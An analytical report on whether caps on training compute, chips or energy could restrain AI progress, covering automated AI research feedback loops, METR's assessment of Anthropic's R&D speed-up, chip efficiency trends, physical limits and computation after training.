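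Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress, but there is much less evidence on whether it depends on scale. A model has to succeed at a task occasionally before developers can reward its successes, so the method may work badly on weak models. Forethought thinks the method probably does depend on scale but knows of no study that measures this cleanly.

Under Plan A, algorithms would be held back while training runs keep growing. Scale-dependent improvements make this harder because they are easier to notice in larger runs. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer, even a badly built one would now outperform an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it. Larger runs may also make entirely new methods worthwhile, so past progress at small scale may be a poor guide to what researchers would find.

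### Davidson's reply

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that scale dependence can inflate estimates of algorithmic progress, but doubts that it distorts AI companies' own figures much. In Davidson's hypothetical example, mixture of experts makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP. Someone comparing today's largest models with those from before the invention would credit the method with a fourfold gain, but the gain would have been only 1.1-fold if training runs had stayed at 10^20 FLOP.

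Companies probably compare models that are closer together than these. Davidson guesses that they measure progress every few months against their own recent methods, so compute has little time to grow between comparisons. In another invented example, a company trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the company reports a 3.3-fold gain. To remove the effect of scale, it could use the 2026 methods in a run of 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, the gain is only 2.5-fold. At that yearly rate, a cap would become ten times weaker in 2.5 years, compared with 1.9 years at the 3.3-fold rate.

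The distortion is larger for methods whose gains grow faster with scale. If the gain in the mixture-of-experts example grows smoothly from 1.1-fold to 4-fold, tripling compute raises it by 13%. For a change as sensitive to scale as the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, tripling compute raises the gain by about 53%. If compute triples each year, comparing methods every four months would reduce the 53% increase between comparisons to 15%.

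Davidson does not know how companies measure progress and wants them to publish the data needed to check. Even if the guess is right, it doesn't solve the problem with public estimates such as the one from Ho and colleagues, who compared models released over more than a decade. Frequent comparisons also come from a period when training runs kept growing, which continued to make new methods worthwhile. They show how much those methods help at the current scale, but not whether researchers would keep finding equally good ones if that scale stopped rising.

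## Whether AI researchers can replace computing power

A cap on research compute limits how many experiments a developer can run. AI systems that do research might make up for this by choosing experiments better and learning more from each one. Better algorithms would also let the developer run more of these systems on the same chips, and those systems could then find further improvements. If this loop is strong enough, efficiency rises faster and faster without new hardware, and a fixed cap soon stops limiting capability. The loop's strength depends on how quickly good ideas run out and how well research labor can replace experiments.

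### How the feedback loop works

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the loop with a toy model. At first, a developer's chips can run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. Each further doubling takes more papers than the last because the easiest ideas have already been found. The table shows three versions of this model.

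| Papers needed for each doubling | Time for each doubling | r | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 months | 0.63 | Progress slows |
| 2, 4, 8 | 2, 2, 2 months | 1 | Steady exponential growth |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 months | 1.71 | Progress accelerates |

In the first row, the work required triples with each doubling but the workforce only doubles, so each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. In the last row, the workforce grows faster than the work, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Taken literally, that version implies infinitely many doublings within eight months, though real progress would slow as methods approached physical limits.

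The quantity r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the work done so far, doubles once. With suitable units, efficiency A and cumulative effort Q are related by:

A = Q^r

On a fixed stock of chips, the number of AI researchers is proportional to A, so Q grows at the rate A. The growth rate of A is r times the growth rate of Q, which gives:

growth rate of A = r × A / Q = r × A^(1 − 1/r)

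If r is above 1, the exponent is positive and growth speeds up as efficiency improves, while if r is below 1, growth slows. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the previous one.

Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a month. If r is 3, the next three doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If r is 0.7, the next four take about 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so efficiency still rises about 30-fold in a little under a year. Even a feedback loop that slows down could therefore greatly weaken a cap on training compute. If training became more efficient at the same rate as running the AI researchers, a 30-fold gain would let a developer do with 10^26 FLOP what previously took 3 × 10^27.

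AI systems could form a very large research workforce. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the chips used to train a leading model could then run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expected the number to reach many millions within a few years. But the first AI systems able to do all the research might have to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of a human expert's thought. At that rate, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people.

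### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate r by comparing past gains in efficiency with the growth in research effort. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers and estimated r at about 1.4 for image recognition, with a range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimates for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve certain logic problems.

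Forethought also made a rough estimate of r for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which suggests an r of about 4. But job counts are a poor measure of work on improving algorithms, since most programmers do other things.

Forethought's best guess for AI was between 1 and 4. It guessed higher than the figure for image recognition because efficiency estimates miss new capabilities and many of the gains from refining a model after training.

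These estimates all come from periods when researchers were getting more computing power every year. Forethought lowered its range for r to between 0.5 and 2 to account for a fixed stock of chips, and within that range the loop could either fade or run away. Ho and Whitfill's later estimate, about 0.3 when only labor grows, suggests that it would fade. Another reason to expect a lower r under a cap is that researchers would no longer find methods that become worthwhile only in larger runs.

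### Limits to parallel work

A thousand AI researchers may not make a thousand times as many discoveries as one. Several may try the same idea, and some experiments cannot start until others have finished. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in an equation for the pace of progress, which in the notation used earlier is:

dA/dt = k × A^(1−β) × F^λ

F is research effort, which combines labor and compute, and β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a lower value means that more effort is wasted when many researchers work at once. If λ is 0.5, a hundredfold increase in effort makes progress only ten times as fast.

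If effort grows in proportion to A, the long-run value of r is λ/β, and the loop accelerates only if λ is greater than β. If β is 0.7, r is 1.4 when researchers lose nothing by working in parallel (λ = 1), but 0.7 when λ is 0.5. Epoch AI's researchers used the same ratio and thought it could exceed 1, although the evidence varied between fields.

Estimates of r from past growth already include the losses from gradually expanding human teams. Adding millions of AI researchers within months could cause larger losses.

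AI systems can also work faster, which avoids some of these losses. Cotra distinguishes a team of ten from a tenfold speed-up, which is as if each researcher lived through ten days for every day that passed outside. Cotra thinks Anthropic probably could not have sped up its research as much by hiring more people, however many.

However, faster thinking does not shorten a training run, and pretraining a leading model can take months. A developer could use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. In Forethought's example, a 30-fold gain lets the developer train in a third of the time and still leaves a 10-fold gain for a more capable model. Forethought concludes that training time would probably delay a runaway loop rather than prevent it. Even under a cap on operations per run, a developer could finish a run of the permitted size sooner by using more chips.

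### Ceilings on the pace of research

Economists often describe how two inputs combine with a constant-elasticity formula. Applied to AI research, it is:

Y = [aL^p + (1 − a)K^p]^(1/p)

Y is the pace of algorithmic progress, L is research labor, including work done by AI, and K is research compute. All three equal 1 today. The weight a measures the importance of labor, and p determines how easily labor and compute can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution is 1/(1 − p).

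If p is above zero, labor alone can raise the pace without limit. At zero, the formula becomes L^a × K^(1−a), the form Tadepalli used, which also has no ceiling. If p is negative, L^p shrinks toward zero as labor grows. With K fixed at 1, the pace then approaches a ceiling:

highest possible pace = (1 − a)^(1/p)

The table gives the pace of progress, relative to today's, when a is 0.5 and research compute stays fixed.

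| p | Elasticity | 10 times the labor | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | About 1,000 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No ceiling |

With ten times the labor, the last four rows differ little. With unlimited labor, they differ enormously.

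To see what this means for a cap, suppose efficiency is tripling annually and each further doubling takes twice as much research effort as the last. A developer then gets unlimited AI labor at once but no more research compute. After t years, efficiency has grown by a factor of:

1 + 1.1 × Y × t

The 1.1 is the natural logarithm of 3. After one year, the gain is about 7-fold if p is −0.4, 36-fold if p is −0.2 and over 1,000-fold if p is −0.1. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would then allow work that takes 7 × 10^26, 3.6 × 10^27 or 10^29 FLOP today, respectively.

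These are upper limits, since no developer would have unlimited labor. In the first case, the gain after three years is about 20-fold, less than the 27-fold gain from the ordinary tripling each year, because the number of experiments stays fixed while ideas get harder to find. A cap on research compute would therefore still slow progress over several years if p were −0.4, but it could fail within months if p were −0.1.

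### Whether evidence from factories applies to AI research

The value of −0.4 comes from manufacturing. Epoch AI cited a 2014 study by Oberfield and Raval, who estimated an elasticity of 0.7 between labor and capital in American factories. Epoch AI argued that bottlenecks this strong would end a software-only singularity before efficiency had improved tenfold, but presented this only as an example.

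Davidson replied in a 2025 note for Forethought that AI research probably has weaker bottlenecks than a factory. Economists' estimates of p range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would limit progress to between 2 and 100 times its current pace. But the studies behind these estimates often cover only about a twofold change in the ratio of labor to capital, while automated research could raise that ratio a thousandfold or more.

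The studies also measure the effect of adding more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how fast AI would progress if a company's researchers were all as good as its best one, compared with all being as good as its median employee. The median guess was six times as fast.

Davidson also expects AI researchers to reorganize the work to take advantage of their large numbers. In most industries, labor and capital replace each other more easily over long periods, perhaps because companies have time to invent new ways of producing things. AI systems might need only days or weeks to invent new ways of doing research. They could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early or turn to methods that take little compute, such as better tools and instructions for existing models. They would need only one good way to get around the compute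 bottleneck.

Based on conversations with AI researchers, Davidson concludes that a ceiling below 10 times today's pace is implausible and that p most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. This is a judgment about what researchers could do, not a measurement. With 100,000 times as much labor, progress would be 20 times as fast if p is −0.2 and over 300 times as fast if p is 0. Davidson estimates a 10 to 40% chance that better software alone raises effective compute at least 100,000-fold within a year.

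Davidson also objects that each experiment needs less computing power as algorithms improve. If training becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs then grow, and progress can keep accelerating whenever r is above 1, even if p is negative.

A skeptic can reply that researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Better algorithms don't allow more of these experiments, because each still uses a fixed share of the chips. Davidson answers that training runs grew faster than the supply of AI chips for a decade, so the world could run far fewer such experiments by the end of it, yet algorithmic progress did not slow. But research teams were also growing, so progress might have been faster with more large experiments.

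Capping the size of training runs would reverse this trend. A developer that kept buying chips while its largest run stayed at 10^26 FLOP could run more full-size experiments each year. If the number of these experiments is what limits research progress, a cap on single runs would loosen that constraint, and only a limit on research compute would keep it in place.

### Two opposite estimates from AI companies

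Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity at AI companies instead of factories. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, the price of computing fell sharply relative to researchers' wages. If computing can easily replace labor, companies should have responded by buying much more of it per employee. The first version of the estimate tests this directly:

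ln(research compute per employee) = elasticity × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

The elasticity of substitution between labor and compute was 2.58, equivalent to a p of about 0.6. At that value, each could easily replace the other, and no ceiling would apply.

The second version counts how many near-frontier experiments a company can afford, instead of the amount of computing. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages because training runs were growing so quickly. Whitfill and Wu therefore added the size of training runs to the equation, and the estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, a company needs labor and experiments in fixed proportions, so extra AI researchers would not speed up progress.

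The condition for a runaway loop depends on which answer is right. If the elasticity is above 1, r only has to exceed 1. If it is exactly 1, labor counts only for its share of the work, so with a = 0.5 the r for labor and compute together has to exceed 2. If it is below 1, the loop runs away only if ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI. However, their equations treat research compute as fixed, so the condition for an elasticity below 1 does not apply if better algorithms also reduce the compute that useful experiments need.

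The data are not enough to determine which version is right. The first uses the better data, but if it described research correctly, adding the size of training runs should not have changed the answer.

The second version has a more basic problem because it lacks yearly figures for research compute. Whitfill and Wu instead assumed that research compute was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Once the equation accounts for training compute, research compute per employee can vary only with the number of employees. The estimate of nearly zero therefore depends largely on headcounts, which also include sales and operations staff.

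### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Evidence from 2026 shows more directly what happens when AI does a large share of the research. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. It accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

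The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. METR found that scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had since March 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other ways of analyzing the scores gave speed-ups between 1.1 and 2.9 times. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that this may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

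*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up in AI progress. METR's estimate that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration is much less certain, and it thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may not have sped up as much.

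Anthropic's redactions make the estimate of AI's share especially hard to check. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also noted that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organizations were unsure what to conclude from it. Outsiders might still disagree about the cause even if they could see all the evidence.

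Anthropic's own estimates changed over the same months. Its public risk report in August described the speed-up from AI as significant, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, and that Anthropic thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

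### What a doubled pace reveals about bottlenecks

According to Cotra, AI must speed up researchers by much more than a factor of two to double the overall pace of progress. Larger training runs also improve capability, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up. Researchers also need experiments to find better methods, which require compute. If labor and compute matter equally and p is zero, labor must increase by the square of the speed-up in methods, or 4- to 9-fold.

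Cotra thinks the increase by October may have been closer to 10-fold, because faster progress had also used up the easier ideas sooner. Anthropic's employees informally report a speed-up of about 12-fold from the company's internal models. That is close to Cotra's figure, but people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them.

These figures are weak evidence about p. To make methods improve three times as fast with fixed research compute, a company would need 9 times as much labor if p is 0, 12 times if p is −0.2 and 22 times if p is −0.4. No measurement of the labor AI provides is precise enough to tell these cases apart. If AI caused most of the speed-up, the evidence counts against Whitfill and Wu's second estimate, in which extra labor achieves nothing. But Anthropic's growing supply of research compute would have eased any bottleneck.

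Kwa has tried to use the amount of code Anthropic's researchers produce to estimate how much AI helps them. That estimate also depends on how easily one kind of work can replace another. Suppose programmers used to spend half their time coding, and every piece of code still needs the same amount of other work. Even if coding became instant, they could produce only twice as much code. A larger increase would mean that other work had also sped up, or that people were writing more code for each useful result, for instance by testing ideas they would once have dropped.

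### Google DeepMind's report of no speed-up

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development at Google DeepMind. AI had automated some parts of the work, but humans remained involved. DeepMind assessed itself, whereas METR assessed Anthropic from outside, and the two companies may use AI in their research to different degrees.

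DeepMind's finding is what one would expect whether research is limited by the work people still do or by the supply of chips. If the limit is people's work, progress could speed up once AI takes over that work, even with the same chips. The finding is therefore not strong evidence that a cap on computing power would restrain AI progress.

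## How better chips and computation after training loosen each kind of cap

It is hard to predict how quickly newer hardware will loosen a cap on electricity or on the number of chips. Much of the recent gain came from making chips calculate with shorter numbers, and chipmakers can't shorten them much further. A cap on training has a different gap, because developers can still let a finished model compute for longer on each task.

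### Trends in speed, energy and cost

Chips work faster with shorter numbers, so growth rates in speed mean little unless the speeds are measured in the same number format, such as 32, 16, 8 or 4 bits (binary digits). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that, for chips from the mid-2000s to 2025, speed at 16 bits doubled every 1.43 years, or grew about 62% a year. The rate at which chips fetch data from memory doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, which makes it harder to keep the faster chips busy.

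Energy efficiency has improved more slowly, since faster chips also draw more power. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) reports that trend and lists a peak of 1.4 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule for the H100. Companies that keep older chips running gain a little less. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing power grew about fourfold a year, so each watt delivered roughly a third more computation annually.

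Performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, but unevenly. It barely changed until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers switched to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. A cap that looks stable for a year or two may therefore loosen suddenly when a new generation of chips arrives.

### Where the gains came from

NVIDIA's chief scientist, William Dally, said in a *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series* lecture (2026) that the speed of a single NVIDIA chip rose 5,000-fold in 12 years. Better manufacturing contributed only a factor of 3, while using shorter numbers contributed a factor of 32. Skipping zeros in the data and selling two large pieces of silicon as one chip each contributed a factor of 2. The remaining factor of about 13 came mostly from instructions that make the chip do many calculations at once.

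Speed doubled every year with all these factors. It would have grown about 52% a year without the shorter numbers, and only 36% without the skipped zeros and the second piece of silicon as well.

Some of these gains are hard to repeat. Chips once spent 20 times as much energy fetching and decoding an instruction as on the arithmetic. Dally puts this overhead at 11% today, so combining more calculations into each instruction can save little more. The latest gains have also relied heavily on shorter number formats, but Epoch AI sees little or no room for formats shorter than 4 bits. *Keynote NVIDIA Hardware for Deep Learning* (Hot Chips, 2023) put the total gain at 1,000-fold, including 16-fold from number formats and 2.5-fold from manufacturing. Nearly all of the further fivefold gain in Dally's later figure came from halving the length of the numbers again and doubling the amount of silicon.

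Better utilization can add to these gains without making the arithmetic faster. NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* reports that its GB300 systems deliver up to 10 times the performance per watt of H100-generation systems on one model and up to 20 times on another. Counting the power used by supporting equipment, peak arithmetic per watt rose only 1.6-fold at 8 bits, or 4.9-fold if the newer chips use 4 bits. If NVIDIA's figures are typical, the factor of 2 to 4 beyond the 4-bit gain comes from faster connections and better memory and software. But these figures are the company's best cases, and they are for running models, not training them.

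Software can also help owners who keep their old chips. The ML.ENERGY Newsletter's *Energy Improvements Over Time* (2026) describes a year of software changes that reduced the energy needed to run the same model on the same hardware.

### Why a count of operations becomes ambiguous

A chip does more work to multiply two 16-bit numbers than two 4-bit numbers. As in long multiplication, it combines every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so halving the length of both cuts the work to about a quarter. Yet the European Commission would count either multiplication as one operation.

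This matters little while everyone uses the same format. In 2025, 16 bits was still the default for training, according to *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends* (2025), and Epoch AI found that new formats have taken three to four years to spread. But NVIDIA is designing its chips for a shift to shorter formats. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) explains that the new Rubin chip has arithmetic units twice as wide for 4-bit and 8-bit work, but no wider for 16-bit work. The chip is 3.5 times as fast as the Blackwell-generation GB200 in the shorter formats, but only 1.6 times as fast at 16 bits.

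The choice of number format can therefore change an estimate of computing power considerably. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt data center full of Rubin chips at 1.6 × 10^20 operations per second at 16 bits, 7 × 10^20 at 8 bits and 1.4 × 10^21 at 4 bits. At 40% utilization, the center would reach 10^26 operations in 18, 4 or 2 days, respectively. An inspector who knew only how long the chips had run could misjudge the number of operations by a factor of nearly nine. The choice also affects national comparisons. IFP, an American think tank, estimated that if the United States exported no chips, it would have 21 to 49 times as much newly produced AI compute as China in 2026, depending on whether one counts Blackwell's 4-bit or 8-bit speed.

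Advertised chip speeds can also mislead. NVIDIA has doubled them by assuming that half the numbers in a calculation are zeros the chip can skip, and its GB300 specifications still list most speeds this way. But Chu and colleagues report that programmers largely ignored the feature because it made models less accurate.

Regulators could instead weight each operation by its length in bits. American export controls already do something similar with total processing performance (TPP), as a commenter on *The case for fine grain monitoring of AI compute advancement* points out. TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits, but Rubin scores 64,000 at 16 bits and 140,000 at 8 or 4 bits, so the weighted measure still depends on the format.

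Weighting operations by bit length would also create a loophole in a cap on training operations. If a 4-bit operation counted as a quarter of a 16-bit one, a developer could perform four times as many operations by switching from 16-bit to 4-bit. The extra operations would be useful if 4-bit training works nearly as well as 16-bit training, and chipmakers are improving the short formats. Dally says NVIDIA's version of 4-bit arithmetic is about as accurate as ordinary 6-bit formats. Counting all operations equally would close the loophole, but inspectors would then have to know which formats a developer used.

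### A data center held at 100 megawatts

Suppose a government limits a data center to 100 megawatts, and its owner replaces all the chips every two years. An H100 needs 1.37 kilowatts, including its share of cooling, networking and other equipment, according to SemiAnalysis's *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, so about 73,000 fit within the limit. A GB200 needs 1.87 kilowatts by SemiAnalysis's figures, so about 53,000 fit. NVIDIA puts the number of Rubin chips that would fit at 40,000. The table shows how many operations the center could perform each year at 40% utilization.

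| Chip | Number of chips | 16-bit operations per year | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 (2022) | 73,000 | 9.1 × 10^26 | 1.8 × 10^27 | Not supported |
| GB200 (2024) | 53,000 | 1.7 × 10^27 | 3.4 × 10^27 | 6.7 × 10^27 |
| Rubin (2026) | 40,000 | 2.0 × 10^27 | 8.8 × 10^27 | 1.8 × 10^28 |

Over four years, the center's output grows 2.2-fold at 16 bits, or 22% a year, and 4.8-fold at 8 bits, or 48% a year. If the owner also switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, it grows 9.7-fold, or 76% a year. Better algorithms would matter more. If they tripled efficiency each year, they would add a factor of 81 over the same four years.

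The figures for Rubin may be too generous. At its highest setting, the chip alone draws 2.3 kilowatts, so 40,000 of them would use 92 of the 100 megawatts, leaving only 8 for everything else. NVIDIA probably assumes that they run at lower power, but then they may not reach their peak speed. At full power, the chip alone performs only about 1.2 times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the H100. Much of the growth at 16 bits therefore depends on how much electricity the rest of the data center needs.

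New chips do not always loosen a power cap. The GB300, an updated GB200, is 50% faster at 4 bits but no faster at 8 or 16 bits, and it uses more power, at 2.12 kilowatts, according to SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*. An owner who replaced GB200s with GB300s would get a third more 4-bit operations from the same 100 megawatts, but 12% fewer 8-bit or 16-bit operations.

Other caps would have affected the same data center differently. The next table shows what its owner, starting with 73,000 H100s, could have four years later. Speeds are peak values in units of 10^18 operations per second.

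| Rule | Chips after four years | Power | 16-bit speed | 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 73,000 H100s | 100 MW | 72 | 144 |
| Cap on power | 40,000 Rubins | 100 MW | 160 | 700 |
| Cap on number of chips | 73,000 Rubins | 183 MW | 292 | 1,278 |
| Cap on total 16-bit speed | 18,000 Rubins | 45 MW | 72 | 315 |
| Freeze on installed chips | At most 73,000 H100s | At most 100 MW | At most 72 | At most 144 |

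The freeze is the only rule under which better chips add nothing. If 5% of the existing chips failed each year, about 19% would be gone after four years. The owner could still switch from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed, and perhaps raise utilization from 40% to 60%. Together these changes would triple the center's useful output, but the owner could make them only once, and H100s have no faster 4-bit mode.

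Under a cap on total performance, replacing H100s with Rubins keeps 16-bit speed constant and cuts the electricity bill by more than half. But if the rule measured only 16-bit speed, 8-bit speed could more than double. Using each chip's highest TPP score would prevent this, because the owner could then install only about 8,250 Rubins, whose combined 8-bit speed would match that of the H100s.

Complying with limits on performance also means giving up more as unrestricted chips improve, so governments come under pressure to relax the limits. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that American export controls created a 23.6-fold gap between the fastest controlled and uncontrolled chips, and that recently proposed changes could shrink it to 3.54-fold.

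### How far physics lets chips improve

Physics sets a minimum for the energy that ordinary computing uses. Most operations on a chip destroy information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1, so after an output of 0 nobody can tell what the inputs were. The Landauer bound, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, says that erasing one bit releases at least this much heat:

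minimum energy = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin, and T is the temperature in kelvins. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10^−21 joules. An H100 uses about 7 × 10^−13 joules for a 16-bit operation, roughly 250 million times that minimum.

Chips cannot get anywhere near 250 million times as efficient with conventional technology, because each operation involves many switches and wires. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimated the practical limit for CMOS, the transistor technology behind nearly all current chips. They added up two costs:

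energy per operation = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per meter × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The first part covers the transistors. A switch needs perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer minimum to work reliably, and a 4-bit operation takes between 30 and 3,000 switches. The second part covers charging the wires between transistors, which now accounts for much of a chip's energy use. Nobody knows how far engineers can improve each of these quantities, so Ho and colleagues drew random values from plausible ranges and repeated the calculation many times.

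The central estimate of the limit is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, equivalent to about 2.9 × 10^14 at 16 bits, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation covers a range from about 40-fold to 1,000-fold. A 207-fold gain would take 16 years if efficiency improved by 40% a year, or 27 years at the 22% a year in the data-center example. Physical limits will therefore probably not stop hardware from weakening an energy cap soon, but they suggest how much the cap can weaken before chipmakers need a different technology.

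The estimate leaves out several technologies. One is computing inside memory, which could save much of the energy used to move data. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) puts the energy that circuits use to multiply and add two numbers at 0.1 to 5 trillionths of a joule, whereas fetching a number from memory can take hundreds. Another is reversible computing, in which the inputs can always be reconstructed from the outputs. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) explains that this is the only way around the Landauer bound. Dally does not consider alternatives to silicon competitive yet.

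No comparable floor is known for algorithms. The Landauer bound sets the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, but not how many bits a computer has to erase to train a capable model. Computer scientists can prove that some precisely defined problems, such as sorting a list by comparing its items, need a minimum number of steps. But "be capable of research" is not a precisely defined problem, and developers can change the data and the learning method as well as the calculation. Conventional chips can therefore loosen an energy cap only up to a rough limit, while there is no known limit on how far better methods can loosen it.

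### Computation after training

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. It can use more tokens to plan, check its work or try again after a mistake. A cap on training operations does not limit the computation this takes at run time.

In *More compute, more capability*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much computation after training helps by giving leading models progressively larger token budgets on several kinds of tasks. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering by about 25%. Models solved about 8% of AISI's short hacking exercises only when given at least 10 million tokens. No model finished "The Last Ones", a longer exercise that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

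The number of tokens an AI agent needs for a task rises roughly in line with the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. With a budget of 2.5 million tokens, the best models could complete hacking tasks of about two hours with 80% reliability. Raising the budget to 50 million tokens increased that task length to 14 hours.

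This sevenfold increase came from using 20 times as many tokens, with no additional training. Whitfill and colleagues' estimate implies that lengthening the time horizon sevenfold through training would take about 75 times as much effective compute. The comparison is rough because the two figures concern different tasks and levels of reliability. The small token budgets also ended some attempts before a capable model could finish. A government that tests models with such budgets would underestimate their abilities and might set its cap too high.

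More tokens do not help on every task. On HealthBench, a medical test, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks the gains are largest where a model can check its own work, for instance by running a program. Newer models also benefited more than older ones, so a model held back by a training cap might gain less from extra tokens than a stronger model would.

A single attempt takes little computation compared with training. Generating a token takes about two operations for each parameter the model uses, so an attempt that generates 30 million tokens with a model using 100 billion parameters takes about 6 × 10^18 operations. A training run of 10^26 operations takes as much computation as about 17 million such attempts. Regulators could hardly count the operations used for every task.

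Caps on chips or energy restrict both training and computation after training, because a chip can't be used for training while it is working on a long attempt. Even without a cap, companies already have to choose between the two. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. That capacity is nonetheless growing faster than the number of operations chips can perform. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The larger figure comes from an index that also accounts for memory and the connections between chips.

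Even a strict cap on chips mainly limits how many long attempts people can make, not how long one attempt can be. For the same model, a billion tokens, enough for a task that would take a person weeks, require about 2 × 10^20 operations. Eight H100s at 40% utilization could perform them in less than a day.

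## What energy and fishing limits show about capped inputs

Governments limited energy use and fishing long before anyone proposed limiting AI chips, and efficiency kept rising in those fields too. Energy is better studied, but fishing is the closest precedent. Many countries restricted the number of boats or days at sea, and crews then learned to catch more fish per boat and per day.

### Efficiency and the demand for energy

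In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient engines and furnaces would increase Britain's demand for coal, because cheaper power would help the economy grow. Many people at the time feared that the country would run out of cheap coal, and others expected these improvements to make it last. "The very contrary is the truth," Jevons wrote, in a passage quoted by Monthly Review. Scottish ironworks, for example, cut the coal they needed for each ton of iron to less than a third, yet their total consumption rose tenfold between 1830 and 1863, so their output must have grown more than thirtyfold. But railways and other industries also needed more iron, so better furnaces may not explain all of the growth.

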